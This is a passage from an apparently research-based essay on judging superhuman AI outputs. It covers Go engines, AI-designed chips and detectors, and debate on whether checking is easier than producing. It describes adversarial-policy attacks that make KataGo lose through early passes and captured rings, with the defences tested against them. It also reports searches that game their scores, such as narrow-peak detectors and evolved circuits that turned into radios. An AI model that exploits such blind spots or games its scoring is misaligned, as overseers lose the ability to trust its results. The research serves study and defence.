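There is nevertheless good evidence that access to engines changed how people play. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army who had no access to an open-source engine. Their moves did not improve significantly, while the moves of players with access improved.

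The change is clearest in the opening. Go players usually start in the corners, where they follow standard sequences called joseki that leave both sides about equally well off. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first eight moves in each corner in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years, the four most popular sequences made up between 8% and 13% of the total. After the public release of the Go engine Leela in February 2017, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37%. One sequence that professionals had almost never played before the release soon accounted for 18.7%.

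Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the sequences' shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as it would if players had gone from choosing evenly among 200 sequences to choosing evenly among 20. By this measure, uncertainty about which sequence will appear fell from about 7.6 bits to 4.3.

The professionals had converged on sequences that engines rated highly, and the strongest players had converged the most. In 2021 the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. These figures describe what people play and don't directly measure how well they can predict an engine. But a professional who has learned these sequences from engines has a good chance of knowing what an engine will do when one of them comes up.

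That knowledge runs out as the game goes on. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard sequences and more on the later stages, "where play diverges unpredictably" and preparing with an engine helps little.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

A match in July 2026 showed a player using this difference between the opening and the rest of the game. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player in the world, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. On equal terms, such a match would hardly be worth holding. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With a difference of 1,285 points, the Elo formula gives the weaker player about one win in 1,600 games. (This is only a rough guide, since engines at that level get their ratings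 by playing other engines.)

Shin therefore placed two handicap stones before KataGo made its first move. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued this head start at about 17 points. He had five hours for each game, then periods of 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and couldn't calculate while Shin was thinking.

Shin lost the first game heavily after KataGo played an early move he hadn't expected (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*). He opened the second game with a long, complicated joseki that Chinese players call "Mi's flying dagger", a more conventional approach than the attacks researchers have found that make Go engines lose to much weaker players. The joseki filled much of the board with moves that both sides could be expected to know, which left KataGo less open space in which to catch up.

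In a sequence like this, a player who departs from the standard replies usually loses points. A beginner might depart from them at any moment, but an engine as strong as KataGo probably won't, so its skill makes its moves easier to predict here. That skill makes them harder to predict in unfamiliar positions, where the best move may be one that no human has thought of. Vinge's argument applies to positions where the engine has knowledge that its opponent lacks, and Shin's opening reduced the number of those positions.

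Shin said afterwards that his plan for the opening had worked, but that the pressure grew in the middle of the game and at one point he thought he was going to lose. He recovered, played the endgame accurately and won by four and a half points. By the endgame, the players have settled most of the board, and a professional can calculate much of what remains.

羊城晚报 also reports that when an engine starts a fight, or ignores a group of its own stones that seems to be in danger, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has a good follow-up. The opponent is reasoning like the spectator who sees the engine play move B. They don't know what the follow-up is, but a strong engine's choice of the move is evidence that there is one. Human players therefore do best to avoid fights and try to keep the lead that the handicap gives them.

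Shin had the same plan for the deciding game. KataGo played its first stone on a different kind of corner point than in the first two games, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Shin replied with a solid move in the opposite corner, and there was no major fight in the middle of the game. He won by eleven and a half points and took the match two games to one. He had two extra stones and far more time to think, so he might have won with a different opening too, and we can't tell from the match how much the familiar sequence in the second game helped him.

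## Whether experts can judge an answer once they see it

Shin Jin-seo couldn't foresee all of KataGo's moves, but he could try to judge a move once it was played. He could work out its purpose, count the points near the end of the game, or assume the move was good because KataGo was so strong.

People judge unforeseen answers from other specialists in the same ways: by understanding why an answer works, measuring whether it works, or trusting whoever proposed it. They can do any of these without the others. Chemists sold aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. They knew it worked because patients felt better after taking it, and many of those patients simply trusted a doctor.

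Understanding is the hardest to get. Someone who understands a design can say what each part contributes and predict what will happen if a part changes. Understanding is also the most useful, because a good explanation can cover conditions beyond those anyone has measured.

### Circuits that look like QR codes

Radio chips contain small metal structures that let some frequencies through and block others, or that split a signal between two paths. Engineers normally build them from textbook shapes such as coils and straight lines. In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues, at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, published a different method in *Nature Communications*. It divides the available area into a grid and determines which squares to fill with metal, producing layouts that look like QR codes.

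The kind of output is therefore a grid of filled and empty squares. The largest grids were half a millimetre across and had 25 squares on each side, which allows 2⁶²⁵ layouts, or about 10¹⁸⁸. Someone who knows only the size of such a grid needs another 625 bits to specify the layout, compared with 432 bits to specify the sequence of a protein of 100 amino acids.

*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of the research, describes how Karahan and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated examples to predict, from a picture of a layout, how the circuit would transmit, reflect and radiate signals. A program then generated 4,000 random layouts, kept the ones whose predicted behaviour came closest to the target, randomly altered those to make 4,000 new ones, and repeated this. It designed a circuit 0.3 millimetres across in about six minutes, whereas traditional methods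 would have taken 21 days.

A search like this can go wrong because it will tend to pick layouts whose performance the neural network overestimates. To check for this, the researchers manufactured a handful of the designs and measured them, and the circuits performed much as the networks had predicted. The measurements are good evidence about those circuits, and nobody had to know how the circuits worked to make them. Uday Khankhoje, one of the researchers, said the devices "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition".

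Two years later, the explanations were still mostly missing. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write that how such structures work "has received little study". (Sengupta also worked on the 2024 paper.) The lack of explanations matters most when a circuit fails. A measurement can show that the circuit misses its target, but designers have no established way to find out which squares caused the failure.

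These designs may be less strange than they look. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, used a similar method to design a filter that passes frequencies up to 7 GHz and, beyond 9.5 GHz, lets through less than a hundredth of the power. They mapped the electric field in the working filter and found patterns resembling paired lines and short side branches, both familiar to engineers who design filters by hand. But this was only one filter, and a designer can't tell from the resemblance which squares to change.

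Zhou and Sengupta asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to explain each layout by describing an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary components that would behave the same way. The model received each layout as rows of text characters and had no calculator or simulator. It traced the metal connections in all 22 layouts, missing only one isolated square. Its numerical predictions were less reliable. For the layouts that came from a search, it predicted responses of roughly the right shape but placed their features about 16% too low in frequency, and it came close to the design frequency in only three of eight cases.

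Using an explanation to repair something is a stricter test of it. The researchers took seven designs that had failed to meet their specifications and let the model change up to twelve of the 324 squares in each, with five simulations to check its attempts. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. In one design, the model identified a patch of metal as a plate connected only to the ground, and changed two squares to connect it to the signal path instead. It predicted that this would reduce the signal loss from 0.80 decibels to 0.42, and the simulation gave 0.46.

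It would take a lot of luck to get that close without some grasp of what the patch was doing. The overall score of five repairs out of seven is harder to interpret, because Zhou and Sengupta didn't compare the model with a program that makes random changes under the same limits. They also tested the repairs only in simulation.

### Detectors that exist only in simulation

LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the arms' relative length by less than the width of a proton, and the returning light reveals the change. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better ways to arrange the lasers and mirrors.

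Ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million arrangements, each with its own distances and reflectivities to set. The researchers described all of these arrangements as settings of one large grid of mirrors and beam splitters, rather than trying them one by one. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so a program can remove a mirror by gradually making it more transparent. The program adjusted up to 463 numbers in each grid to make the detector more sensitive, with penalties for unrealistic amounts of laser power.

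After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found at least 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a proposed successor to the current detectors, even when the researchers tuned Voyager's settings for each task. One design, for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge, was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times as much space (4.1³).

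These figures all come from Finesse, a program that simulates detectors. Nobody can build a full-size detector just to check one design. LIGO made its first detection more than 20 years after construction began.

The simulation calculated each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, the program often found designs with extremely narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies it was checking, because it was maximising a score that ignored most of the range. Such a detector would get an excellent score but miss most of a real signal, which spreads across the frequencies in between.

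A less obvious problem was heat, which causes tiny vibrations in the mirrors' coatings. The search that produced the designs left these out. When Krenn and colleagues calculated the resulting noise for their simplified designs, they found it "unacceptably high" in the ones where light bounced between mirrors placed close together. They reran the optimisation with a minimum distance of five metres instead of ten centimetres, because a longer path allows a wider beam, which reduces the noise. They write that their all-purpose design still needs better coatings to get the full benefit at low frequencies.

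There may be more problems of this sort. The team's project page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, lists noise sources that the search still leaves out, including heat in the suspensions that hold the mirrors, and says that adding them may change which designs are best. Some parts would also have to match their design values to within about 0.1%. The page and the paper disagree on whether the search accounted for laser noise, which matters to anyone relying on the sensitivity figures.

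Later, in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate Finesse. Within hours, they found better designs than the older method had found in five days. But the network's score only estimates what Finesse would predict, which puts it one step further from the real detector, so a careful designer would still run the best designs through Finesse.

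Krenn and colleagues also wanted to know why their designs worked. Rana Adhikari, who had led the work on optimising LIGO, told Quanta Magazine in *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the early outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The researchers simplified them by removing every part that made almost no difference to the sensitivity, but one design still took months to understand.

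In that design, the light takes a three-kilometre detour before it reaches the sensor. Light pushes on the mirrors it hits, and slight fluctuations in its brightness make the push vary, which creates noise. The same fluctuations are also present in the light itself. The detour shifts the light so that the two effects largely cancel at the sensor. Russian physicists had identified the underlying principles decades earlier, but according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had pursued them in an experiment.

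The researchers could directly test their explanation of a design aimed at supernovae. They thought the signal grew because light moved a pair of ten-gram mirrors. They ran the simulation again with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move. The comparison showed that the movement made the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding only a little noise.

To make the neutron-star design simple enough to explain, the researchers gave up half its sensitivity, which would reduce the volume of space it could observe to about an eighth. Their explanation of the simpler detector may leave out whatever made the original twice as sensitive. The paper works through three designs in this way and leaves most of the others for the scientific community to explore.

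### Is checking easier than producing?

AI alignment researchers disagree about how far people could rely on checks like these if the answers came from much more powerful systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people can't tell by inspecting a powerful AI's output whether it will have good consequences, because the real world is too large and too poorly understood for anyone to trace those consequences in advance.

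Paul Christiano replied that this doesn't fit practical experience, because in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. If he is right, people could give AI systems hard research problems, including how to make AI safe, and check the results. John Wentworth thinks this would often fail, for the same reason that shops are full of flawed products. Buyers don't know which flaws to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He says that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or fridge, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed.

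Both design cases support Yudkowsky's point about inspection. Nobody could tell how a wireless circuit would perform by looking at its squares, and Adhikari said that if his students had brought him one of the detector designs, he would have called it ridiculous. When a student showed Mario Krenn a computer-designed experiment for entangling two particles of light (linking their quantum states) without the two ever having interacted, Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that the experiment would work, and a team in China built it successfully in 2024.

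But besides inspecting an output, experts can calculate, simulate, build and measure, and those methods corrected the first impressions. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where nobody can fully test an output without risking permanent consequences. If a wireless circuit is bad, the laboratory loses a chip. If the output is a plan to release a genetically modified insect that spreads by itself, however, a small trial might not show what the insect would do across a continent, and the full release might be impossible to undo.

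Christiano's claim also fits the two cases, because the programs found their designs by testing candidates. Finding a design took a huge number of tests, while checking the finished design with the same test takes only one. But you learn almost nothing from repeating that test, because the search has already selected designs that pass it, and the detectors with the narrow peaks would have passed every time.

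The useful checks were the ones the search hadn't used, such as manufacturing a circuit or calculating the vibrations in a mirror's coating. These were much easier than finding the designs, but someone had to think of them, and Wentworth's argument applies to that step. Physicists thought of checking the coatings because thermal noise was already a familiar problem in gravitational-wave detectors. They would have been much less likely to catch a kind of noise nobody had heard of.

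One of Wentworth's favourite examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It cools a room by blowing hot air outside, but that air comes from the room, so warm air seeps in from outside to replace it. A buyer who holds a hand in front of the vent feels cold air and concludes that the machine works well. Like the detector scores that covered too few frequencies, this test is accurate but measures the wrong thing, in this case the temperature of the air at the vent instead of the temperature of the room.

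Other flaws take a long time to appear. Customers could check the taste and price of partially hydrogenated vegetable oil right away, but food companies sold it for most of the twentieth century before researchers established that its trans fats raise the risk of heart disease.

Wentworth also argues that a comparison people borrow from computer science doesn't show that checking is easier than solving in general. People who have thought a lot about NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, often come to feel that it is. In sudoku, for example, filling in a large grid can be very hard, but checking a completed one is easy. But problems are only in NP if their solutions are easy to check, so their being easy to check is no evidence about problems outside it, such as which fridge will suit a family best over the next 15 years.

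Some of his readers objected that he was attacking a stronger claim than Christiano's. Someone who fails to notice that a chair will hurt their back would still find it much harder to build a better chair. Checking a product can be hard and still be easier than making it, so the flaws in household goods don't refute Christiano's claim.

For safety, though, it isn't enough that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Wentworth answered that one property we can't check can make the whole plan fail if our survival depends on it. Likewise, an output can fall outside the safe set S because of one property that nobody measured. Measuring how a circuit transmits signals can settle whether it is a good filter, but not whether it will overheat in a medical implant.

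Much therefore depends on whether people know which properties matter. For a phone circuit, engineers have a fairly complete list of these properties and can test most of them before anyone buys the phone. For an output that could affect the world in many ways, the list would be much longer and probably incomplete. So the two design cases are better evidence for Christiano's view of narrow engineering problems than for his hope of handing over research on AI safety.

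### Advice from liars

People who can neither understand an answer nor measure how well it works may have to decide whether to trust its source. Yudkowsky suggested using chess to test whether such people could still benefit from advice when some of their advisers were lying. Zane, a user of the online forum LessWrong, organised the games and described the first in *Deception Chess* (2023).

The experiment needs players at three levels. The weakest player faces an opponent who would normally win. Three advisers, all stronger than the opponent, suggest moves and argue about them, but two of the three secretly want the player to lose.

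In the first game, an amateur named Alex played against Komodo 12, a chess program set to a modest level. Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam were the liars. Zane very roughly estimated the ratings at 800–900 for Alex, 1200–1300 for the program and 1500–1600 for the advisers. With a 400-point gap between Alex and the program, the Elo formula predicts that Alex would score about one point in eleven games without help, counting a draw as half a point.

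Alex won, but he was wrong about his advisers. At the end, he thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest one.

His mistake did little damage because he had concentrated on judging the moves. He compared the positions the suggested moves would lead to, and found this much easier than coming up with the best move himself, as Christiano would expect. When all three advisers agreed, he took it as a strong sign the move was good.

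At move 21, knowing who was honest could even have hurt Alex. Zane honestly recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he tried to talk Alex out of it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex played something safer. When they analysed the game with an engine afterwards, they found that the queen really could have been trapped, so Zane's recommendation was bad and Aphyer's made-up warning was good advice.

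The presence of liars also made good advice harder to use. Later in the game, Zane saw a way to simplify into a winning position, but it involved a sacrifice. Everyone was suspicious of it, and Alex chose another move.

Aphyer had planned to give mostly honest advice, earn Alex's trust and betray him near the end. He never got the chance, because the program played much worse than he expected and soon had a lost position. He thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough.

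In the second game, Max, who was new to chess, also played against a computer program, with advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. They could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued about general principles, and the honest adviser struggled to show why his were better. When Max was worried about running out of time, one of the dishonest advisers urged him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder. Max took the rook, and the program took his queen and checkmated him soon afterwards.

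Max said after the game that he was sure the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying. He had recognised at least one liar but still lost, while Alex won despite misjudging his advisers. Recognising a liar doesn't help a player much if he can't tell which of the liar's suggestions are bad, or if he recognises the liar too late.

Zane never managed to organise a third game, and one win in two games is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The two games also differed in the player's skill, the opponent and the advisers. Max sometimes misread chess notation and made moves that nobody had suggested. Neither player faced the same opponent without advice, so we can't tell how much the advisers helped or hurt. The liars were also amateurs who, by Aphyer's own account, weren't very good at deception.

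The players could have settled most of these arguments in seconds by using a strong chess engine, as they did after the first game to find out who had been right about the queen. They would still have had to trust the engine, but it would have had a long record of finding better moves than people can.

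## Whether a strong record guarantees the next result

When people call a chess engine predictable, they often mean that it will win. They reason that because the engine has nearly always found good moves, its next move will be good too. This prediction about the result depends on the rarely stated premise that future positions will resemble past ones.

A perfect record is easy to interpret if the next task comes at random from the same pool as the past ones. When a system has succeeded at all n of its past tasks, a common rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that ELF OpenGo, a superhuman Go program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. For 20 wins, the rule gives a limit of about 15%, and a thousand straight wins would lower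 it to about 0.3%. But the limit applies only to the same pool of tasks, in this case games against professionals trying to play good Go.

The pool of problems can change unintentionally. When Claude ran protein design programs, 27% of the 1,320 designs bound their targets, but none of the designs for one of the 15 targets did. If every design had a 27% chance of binding, and that target received the average of 88 designs, the probability that all 88 would fail is about one in a trillion. That target was almost certainly harder than the others, so their success rate would have been a bad guide to it.

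### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched for Go positions that KataGo handles badly. They trained a second program, the attacker, by having it play against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from the games. When planning a move, the attacker used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's reply. The researchers could give that network any position and read its output, but they didn't use its internal settings. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

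The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, so the attacker passed as well and won on points. A few of its stones were still inside KataGo's territory, and under the computer scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for that area. Human players would normally agree to count such stones as captured, so these wins rested partly on a technicality.

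The researchers then removed passing from the legal moves KataGo could choose whenever a pass could still affect the outcome. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The researchers then trained an attacker against the modified program, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually does not defend the group until it is too late.

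KataGo plays better when it searches more before each move, and its users measure search in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players. At that setting, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

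The attacker loses to human amateurs, even though its 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, which would make it by far the best Go player in the world. Elo ratings place every player on a single scale, so they can't describe a case in which an amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, which had won all those games against professionals.

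Every move KataGo made in these games was legal, so anyone predicting only the kind of output would have been right every time, but would nearly always have been wrong to predict a win for KataGo. Blocking early passes worked because a pass is a distinct move that code can easily recognise. In the ring attack, KataGo loses by putting ordinary stones in the wrong places, so a programmer would need a way to tell which moves lose before blocking them.

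KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. That makes sense if dangerous rings are rare in normal play. Suppose a ring decides one in every 100,000 ordinary games. Someone who plays 1,000 games then has a 99% chance of never seeing this happen, but an attacker who can steer the game towards a ring will expose the same weakness almost every time.

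KataGo's record is still a good guide for an amateur reviewing a game, but not for someone whose opponent gains from finding the cases where KataGo fails.

### Three defences

After the attack became public, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program learned to beat the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it could also beat attackers that had trained against the new version.

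Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, instead of the convolutional network KataGo used. A convolutional network builds up its assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local way of judging groups that fails for large ones.

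| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
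| Same version | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same version | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Even 512 visits are well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman.

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no apparent reason and then needs to capture one back. But recapturing would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so the move KataGo needs isn't one it can output. The attacker wins by exploiting this limit.

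The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker did well against the nine-round version at 512 visits but won only 4% of games at 4,096. However, the ninth-round attacker, which trained for longer than the earlier ones, still won 42% at 65,536. A low win rate may therefore show only that one attacker failed to find the weakness.

The vision transformer is a weaker test of superhuman play because *Vision transformer*, a page from the same project, rates the program as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. Still, its losses show that this weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never encounter the strategies that would expose its mistakes.

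In the nine-round training, learning to defend against new attacks took one-eighteenth as much computing as finding them. But KataGo's training on one sort of ring didn't reliably carry over to the next, even though to a human player the new rings differed only slightly from the old ones and were no harder to handle. The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

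KataGo has changed a great deal since those tests. Fixes for blind spots continued through 2025, according to its *Extra Networks* page. According to KataGo's training log, the first official release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. The log lists them as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models, but it has no results against ring attacks. Its ratings come from about 2.1 million games, all between KataGo networks, whereas the attackers in Tseng's study were dangerous because they played unlike any KataGo network. The new versions may be much harder to beat after years of extra training, but only tests against newly trained attackers could show that.

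### Predicting success instead of the answer

A system that sometimes fails can still be useful if people know when it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes that researchers predict whether a system's output will be valid, meaning correct, safe or good by some other chosen measure, instead of trying to predict the output itself.

The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. Each has an average validity of 62.5% across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. System A's performance depends on the bends and system B's on the fog. Predicting how C or D will perform requires knowing both. E and F follow no simple pattern.

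Suppose that validity means arriving safely, and that A and E have the same record, but A fails on exactly the most winding three-eighths of roads. Passengers can make A reliable by refusing to use it on those roads, so that they always arrive safely. They can't do this with E because they can't tell its bad trips from its good ones. However many trips they refuse, they should expect about 62.5% of the rest to succeed.

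*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's validity envelope as the conditions in which it is predictably good. Formally, this is the largest set of cases in which expected validity is at least ω and forecast error is at most σ. Without the limit on forecast error, the envelope could include cases where average validity is acceptable but nobody can say which attempts will fail, and without the minimum validity, it could include cases where the system always fails.

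To find these cases, researchers can train an assessor, a separate model that estimates how likely a system is to succeed at a task. Unlike a checker, the assessors discussed here make their estimate before the system answers. The user sets a threshold and rejects any task whose estimated probability of success falls below it.

In one experiment that the paper describes, an assessor predicted whether versions of the language model GPT-3 would correctly reformat pieces of data. The researchers rejected every task to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success, about a fifth of the total. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, so the share of correct answers rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. That is worthwhile for anyone paying for each answer, but nearly a third of the remaining answers were still wrong.

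In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested assessors on a larger scale. They took the results of 41 language models on 11,383 difficult exam questions and trained 12 simple assessors for each model, making 492 model-assessor pairs. The only input to the assessors was the text of each question, converted into numbers.

Most of the assessors were barely better or worse than chance at giving a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and the best assessors did it about 70% of the time.

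The researchers then worked out what share of questions a user could accept while keeping the model's accuracy above a given level. The best pairs did well at a target of 80%, which isn't surprising, because the best model already answered 75% of the questions correctly. The share fell drastically at 90% and was close to zero for every pair above 95%. The assessors did even worse on a second set of questions, which differed from the ones they had trained on.

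The assessor in one of the best pairs gave GPT-4o only a 35% chance of correctly answering a long legal question about a shop owner who carried cash into Canada, and GPT-4o got it right. Among the questions GPT-4o got wrong, the ones this assessor had rated most likely to be answered correctly were short, and many looked easy. The assessor seems to have used length and subject as signs of difficulty, which helps on average but misses the failures that would also surprise a person.

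Pacchiardi and colleagues meant their assessors as baselines for others to beat, so these results don't show the limit of what assessors can do. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-4o, and a better model would raise the share of acceptable questions even with the same assessor. The drop on unfamiliar questions is harder to dismiss because it affects the method itself. An assessor learns from past cases, so its forecasts, like the record it was meant to improve on, depend on new cases resembling past ones.

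### When a system rates its own chances

Many systems estimate how likely they are to succeed. In the GPT-3 experiment, the models' own confidence predicted success slightly better than the assessor did. For the largest model, its average squared error was 0.096, compared with 0.125 for the assessor. But getting the model's own estimate requires running the model first, and later training can make such estimates less accurate.

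KataGo's network learned from the outcomes of its own games to estimate the chance of winning from any position. Wang and colleagues found that in the games KataGo lost to the ring attacker, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. Anyone using the estimate to decide whether to trust KataGo's next move would have been most confident during the moves that led to the capture. More search made the estimate more accurate, but the attacker still won most games even at 10 million visits.

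AlphaFold also gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the predicted structure around it would match a laboratory measurement. Scores above 90 mean very high confidence. Scores below 50 often mark stretches that have no fixed shape, so even a low score can be informative.

A high score can mislead because it covers less than it seems to. Two parts of a protein may both score above 90 even when AlphaFold's prediction of their relative position is unreliable. A separate estimate measures that reliability, and a user who looks only at the first score will miss the problem.

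The score also doesn't indicate under what conditions the protein takes the predicted shape. The human protein 4E-BP2, which helps to control how cells make other proteins, has no stable structure on its own, but part of it forms a helix when it attaches to a partner. AlphaFold predicts this helix with high confidence even when given 4E-BP2 alone, though a chemist would not find it in a test tube of the pure protein.

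Design programs such as BindCraft are a harder test of AlphaFold's confidence scores because they search for amino-acid sequences that raise those scores. Like the program that beat KataGo, the search can find cases where the model's estimate is too high, even though nobody intends it as an attack. AlphaFold learned mostly from proteins that exist in nature, and reliable scores on those proteins don't guarantee reliable scores on sequences that a program chose because they score well.

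## What an output can do once it is used

The effects of any output depend on the person or system that acts on it. A protein design with a misleading confidence score does no harm while it sits in a file. It can do harm once a laboratory makes the protein, and how much depends on whether the protein goes into a test tube or a patient.

The physical effects of a chess move depend on what carries it out. Software changes an image on a screen, while a robot arm swings across a table. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy who had reached for a piece before the robot finished its turn. The accident had nothing to do with whether the robot's move was good or legal.

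Write c(y) for what happens when consumer c acts on output y. The safe set for that consumer is then

S_c = {y in Y : the harm done by c(y) is below the stated limit}.

Replacing the screen with the arm changes S_c, although the engine and its set of legal moves, Y, stay the same.

Whatever uses an output can also limit what the output can do. Suppose a lamp turns on only if the output it receives begins with the letter A. Even if the output comes from a program that designs proteins of 100 amino acids, the lamp can only be on or off. But even when an output has few possible effects, they can be serious, as with the controller that can only open or shut a dam's floodgates.

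### A circuit with disconnected parts that mattered

It is hard to list everything a consumer might do with an output, even when the consumer is a mass-produced chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a 1996 experiment with a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can rewire by loading bits into its memory. According to the magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicone*, loading a different program can turn such a chip from an amplifier into a modem.

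Thompson used a corner of the chip containing 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which of its neighbours it took input from. The circuit had to distinguish two tones by outputting a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or an external timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cycle of the tones lasted about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal took to pass through a cell, and many people thought the task was impossible.

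His program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played the tones for five seconds, and scored the circuit on how far apart its average voltages were. The highest-scoring strings were the most likely to supply material for the next 50, with a few random changes. After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held constant the outputs of as many as he could without impairing its performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the result. Holding the output of one of these constant still severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic fields, neither of which appears on a circuit diagram.

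The circuit worked over the temperature range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. When he loaded the same bits into a different corner of the same chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7%. The two corners were identical in the chip's specification, so the specification wasn't enough to predict what the bits would do.

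No string of bits could damage the chip, because all its internal connections ran one way and so could never join two outputs together. Thompson could therefore load random strings without checking them first. As far as damage to the chip was concerned, every member of Y was in the safe set, including circuits that nobody understood. The chip's designers provided this guarantee, and it didn't cover anything plugged into the chip. If the output pin had controlled a heater instead of feeding a voltmeter, a random string could have left the heater on.

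### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes another search on real hardware, run a few years later, for oscillators, which are circuits whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. The circuits were meant to oscillate at 25,000 cycles a second, using ten transistors and none of the capacitors that usually set the timing. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that Layzell also had to reward circuits for producing any strong signal, even noise.

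Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were acting as radio receivers, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers, with metal tracks on the circuit board as the aerial. Those signals were steady enough to pass the two-millisecond test.

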